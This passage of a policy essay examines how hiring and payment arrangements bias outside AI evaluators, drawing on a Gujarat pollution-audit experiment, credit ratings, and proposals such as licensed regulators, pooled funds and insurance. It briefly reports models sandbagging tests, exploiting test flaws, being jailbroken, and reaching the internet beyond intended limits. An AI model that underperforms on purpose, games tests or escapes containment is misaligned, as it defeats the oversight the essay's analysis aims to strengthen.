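Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or by 0.11 with the most extreme readings capped. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened to close or cut off power to most plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so when a plant was slightly over.

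#### The same auditors, reporting differently

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. This difference can't be due to the new system attracting more honest auditors, because the same firms wrote both sets of reports.

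The result is less informative about sincere people, because auditors who invent readings know they are doing it. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators do the same. The experiment shows that structure can restrain dishonesty, but not that it removes unconscious bias. The earlier experiment, in which professional auditors approved more of a company's accounts when they read that the company had hired them, is better evidence about unconscious bias.

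Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

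They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee without re-checks would let auditors pocket the extra money, and re-checks without random assignment would still give auditors a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part might therefore see very little benefit. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people who re-check them.

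### Credit ratings, and what a good name is worth

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because companies that issue bonds often choose and pay the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose. Because both agencies rated the same companies, the difference can't be due to one having safer clients, although the agencies may also have used different methods.

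Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, examined a single agency. The team that monitored complex debt securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the team responsible for winning business did. Nobody assigned staff to these teams at random, and people who monitor a security later may know more about it. Still, the gap between the teams' judgements predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade.

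Regulators responded to such problems without changing who does the hiring. In 2002 Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended making companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement for rating agencies to be paid upfront. When Duflo and colleagues wrote, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed what auditors gain by pleasing a client.

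Some evidence suggests that concern for their reputation can keep evaluators accurate even when the companies they evaluate pay them. In a companion paper on the same Gujarat market, the researchers found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices. A clean factory may pay extra for a report that people believe. Reputation should matter even more in AI, where there are few evaluators and experts read their reports closely. METR, for instance, publicly rejected part of Anthropic's reasoning about the risks of automated research, although its work depends on access that developers grant. But Duflo and colleagues warn that even in American markets dominated by a few large auditors or agencies, reputation has not kept reports reliably accurate.

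### How outside testing of AI works in 2026

Much outside testing still depends on agreements between a developer and an evaluator it has invited. The terms have improved since the first such tests, and some are generous.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It gives evaluators early versions of its models. When the work requires it, they may also get versions with fewer safeguards and the model's written reasoning, which can reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst that someone could do with the models. It published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

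OpenAI also controls much of what evaluators can publish. Contract terms that it released require work to be "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing" before publication. They also treat an evaluator's own findings about an unreleased model, and the terms themselves, as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators have published their work after such a review. Nothing in its account suggests that it has blocked an unfavourable report, but an evaluator could not easily have disclosed this if it had happened.

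METR is more independent of developers. It is funded by donations, and its founder Beth Barnes wrote that it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). METR discloses that it does accept free access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. For a report on the risks of AI agents in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read unpublished evidence. According to METR, each company could decide which of that evidence became public but had no editorial control. This arrangement is better for readers than a veto over the whole report, but a company could still withhold the evidence that best supported a criticism, or decline to take part next time.

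Limited time also constrains evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies to state the longest period of continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One answered more than three weeks and another more than two. Short tests tend to make models look safer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on how well models carried out simulated cyberattacks. Letting the models process ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the test stopped. An honest evaluator with too little time or computing power could report that a model failed at a dangerous task that a patient attacker would have got it to complete.

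#### Choosing among honest evaluators

Evaluators also have to make judgements on which experts can reasonably differ. METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The estimate was about 13 hours if METR counted every success, but about 6 hours if it excluded those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. METR disclosed the adjustment, but another evaluator might have had equally good reasons to handle the doubtful cases differently.

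Choosing its own evaluator gives a developer influence over the result even if nobody lies. Suppose that seven of ten honest evaluators would pass a borderline model and three would fail it. If a government assigned one at random, the model would have a 30% chance of failing. A developer that knew the evaluators' habits could choose one of the seven and be sure of passing. Its staff might also sincerely prefer the evaluator whose methods seem most sensible to them, and those would probably be the methods most like their own. In time the three stricter evaluators would lose business and might close, and the remaining seven would look like a consensus.

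A fee that doesn't depend on the result doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 per model and hopes to test four more models for the same developer. It keeps its fee for the current report whatever it finds. But if an alarming report would lower its chance of getting the later work from 90% to 50%, it would lose an average of $800,000 by reporting honestly. OpenAI's promise removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, much as upfront fees did for rating agencies, but the developer still decides whom to hire next.

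### Five ways to arrange it

The main proposals differ in who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who can end the relationship.

| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Conflict that remains or arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with pay that doesn't depend on results | The developer | The developer | The developer, by not renewing | The evaluator wants more work |
| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, by switching; the government, by revoking the licence | Regulators may compete to be undemanding |
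| Pooled fund with assignment by government | The government, ideally by lottery | All large developers | The government | Evaluators may try to please officials, or whoever runs the fund |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Politicians | Political goals may affect what officials test or publish |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer picks an insurer, which picks its own inspectors | The developer, through premiums | The developer, by changing insurer; the insurer, by refusing cover | Insurers care only about losses they would have to pay |

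#### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose and switch between them. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and any that failed to meet the government's goals could lose their licence. They hope competition will draw investment and talented engineers into regulatory technology, which governments are bad at developing.

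Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and the plan would let Anthropic choose its own regulator. He and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed. They warn that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and they cite two past failures of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, governments did not formally oversee the credit rating agencies, and the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration lacked the money to supervise Boeing properly.

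The normal system in Gujarat was uncomfortably similar to this plan. The state certified auditors, factories chose among them, and the regulator could strike off the dishonest ones. Hadfield and Clark would reply that under their plan governments would check results, which Gujarat's regulator mostly didn't do. That is a good answer for self-driving cars, because officials can count accidents, but they have nothing to count when the risk is a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. In Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons, a group of experts would have to judge whether a regulator's tests justified "high confidence" in a model, so the strength of the check would depend on how demanding those experts were.

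Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. But there may be no more frontier developers than regulators, which would remove that advantage. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is difficult to sustain in a market that small.

Legislators are already trying versions of the idea, including the FRONTIER Act, which provides for licensed evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes others. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five approved organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from liability.

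*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers that accept private oversight gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball is a fellow at Fathom, the group behind SB 813, which also favours voluntary certification. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and argues that several approaches should compete because nobody yet knows which is best, which is sensible while the science is young. But a strict certifier would then lose clients, some to lenient rivals and some because they chose to go uncertified. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, roughly three in ten plants filed no report, and the researchers saw signs that especially dirty plants were among them.

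A disinterested designer could keep the licences and private expertise but take away the developer's choice of regulator. Instead of competing for clients, regulators could compete for a larger share of assignments, awarded according to how accurate their work proved in re-checks. They would still have a reason to invest in better tests.

#### A common fund

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared fund, because charity is too unpredictable to support enough evaluators. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the first money and bring the founding members together.

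Paying evaluators from a pooled fund weakens each developer's hold over its own evaluator. But if the industry ran the fund, the developers together would become the client. An evaluator could safely criticise one company, but it might hesitate to report that the whole industry's tests were inadequate. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", and its members would have an interest in deciding when they are appropriate. A levy set by law, with evaluators assigned by lottery, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. Anthropic suggested random assignment in June 2026, but its later draft omitted it.

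The cost of independent evaluation should not be an obstacle. AVERI, a nonprofit that wants independent safety audits of frontier models, is seeking $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $6.5 million a year. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue alone, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, would raise about $67 million a year, enough to fund ten organisations of that size.

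Re-checks would need to be more frequent than in Gujarat, because there are fewer AI models than factories. If officials re-check a fifth of reports, an evaluator that files ten false ones has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked, but an evaluator that files only three has a 49% chance. For frontier models, it would make sense to repeat part of every evaluation.

#### Making insurers pay for mistakes

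The AI Frontiers essay, republished by LawAI, objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers under most of these plans. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk stands to lose money if they are wrong.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion. If it sets its price as though the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 in 1,000 when the true chance is 1 in 100, it collects about $10 million a year for a risk that costs it $100 million a year on average. An ordinary evaluator that made the same mistake might lose only its reputation. Insurers therefore have a reason to hire strict inspectors and reward developers that reduce the danger. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points to car insurers that offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive. The author works for a start-up that insures AI, so he also has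 a stake in the argument.

Insurers have no financial incentive to reduce damage beyond what they cover, and legal liability is similarly limited against a company that couldn't pay for all the harm it caused. Insurers will also learn slowly because, like developers, they could easily go ten years without a disaster even if they underestimate the risk. Their managers could undercharge throughout that time and still look successful.

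Many insurers don't currently want to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether they have the controls they claim. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify such claims. Compulsory insurance would create demand for such checks, but insurers would still need competent evaluators to do them.

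Trout (2024) suggests that the government insure developers against disasters and charge each one according to its risk. This would solve the shortage of willing insurers, but it would also let politicians set the price. As Trout acknowledges, no government could pay for the worst outcomes either.

### Whether anyone else has the expertise

Developers can reasonably object that few outsiders are able to do this work. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked for a review of its methods partly because the experiments needed equipment and skills that are rare outside large AI companies. Barnes says METR has to compete with those companies for staff. OpenAI also reported that in 2026 two outside testing partners let its models reach the public internet during cybersecurity tests, beyond the intended limits. A badly run evaluation can itself be dangerous, though developers have had similar accidents.

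This is a good argument for letting developers help evaluators, but a much weaker one for letting them choose evaluators, pay them directly or approve their reports. Gujarat got more accurate reports from largely the same audit firms. A government could likewise let METR and its competitors continue testing models and change only who assigns and pays the evaluators.

Developers could keep supplying technical advice, as OpenAI did in its 2026 playbook. To its credit, the company recommended giving models better tools and larger budgets in tests of dangerous abilities, which makes a worrying result more likely. But evaluators should be free to reject such advice, and readers should be able to see what the company recommended.

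Because the pool of experts is small, the same people also move between developers, evaluators and government. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Paul Christiano also worked there before founding the research centre from which METR grew, leading AI safety work at a US government institute, and joining the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Both have done a lot to make outside testing possible, and there is no reason to doubt their integrity. But cultural capture usually happens through close professional ties, even among people who disagree. Evaluators could counter this by hiring more people from universities and from fields such as aviation safety, and training them in AI.

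### Whether politicians would capture the evaluators

Government testers have already found problems that a developer would rather not hear about. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute found a single method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The institute's staff don't need contracts from OpenAI, but they do depend on its cooperation because, as Hadfield and Clark point out, neither Britain nor the United States requires developers to submit to such tests.

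Government bodies that test AI also depend on politicians. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed officials to develop methods for testing dangerous models, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The international group of such bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name, and says it has refocused on the science of measurement to "support confident adoption" (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026)). The new names don't prove that anyone has softened a test, but a government that wants businesses to adopt AI, or wants its own companies to beat China's, has a reason not to publicise alarming results. Officials might also use a bad test result to punish a company they dislike, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests.

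Letting a minister choose the evaluator instead of the developer would therefore replace one conflict of interest with another. Assigning evaluators by public lottery would keep either from picking a favourite. Fixed terms would make it harder to dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome finding. A legal duty to publish results after a short delay, with only real security secrets removed, would limit what either side could hide. If institutes in several countries repeated some of the tests, a government that pressed its own evaluators to soften or exaggerate a result would risk exposure.

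None of these measures can make a government act on what evaluators find. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator had a record of cutting off their electricity. An accurate warning about an AI model would need a similarly credible threat behind it.
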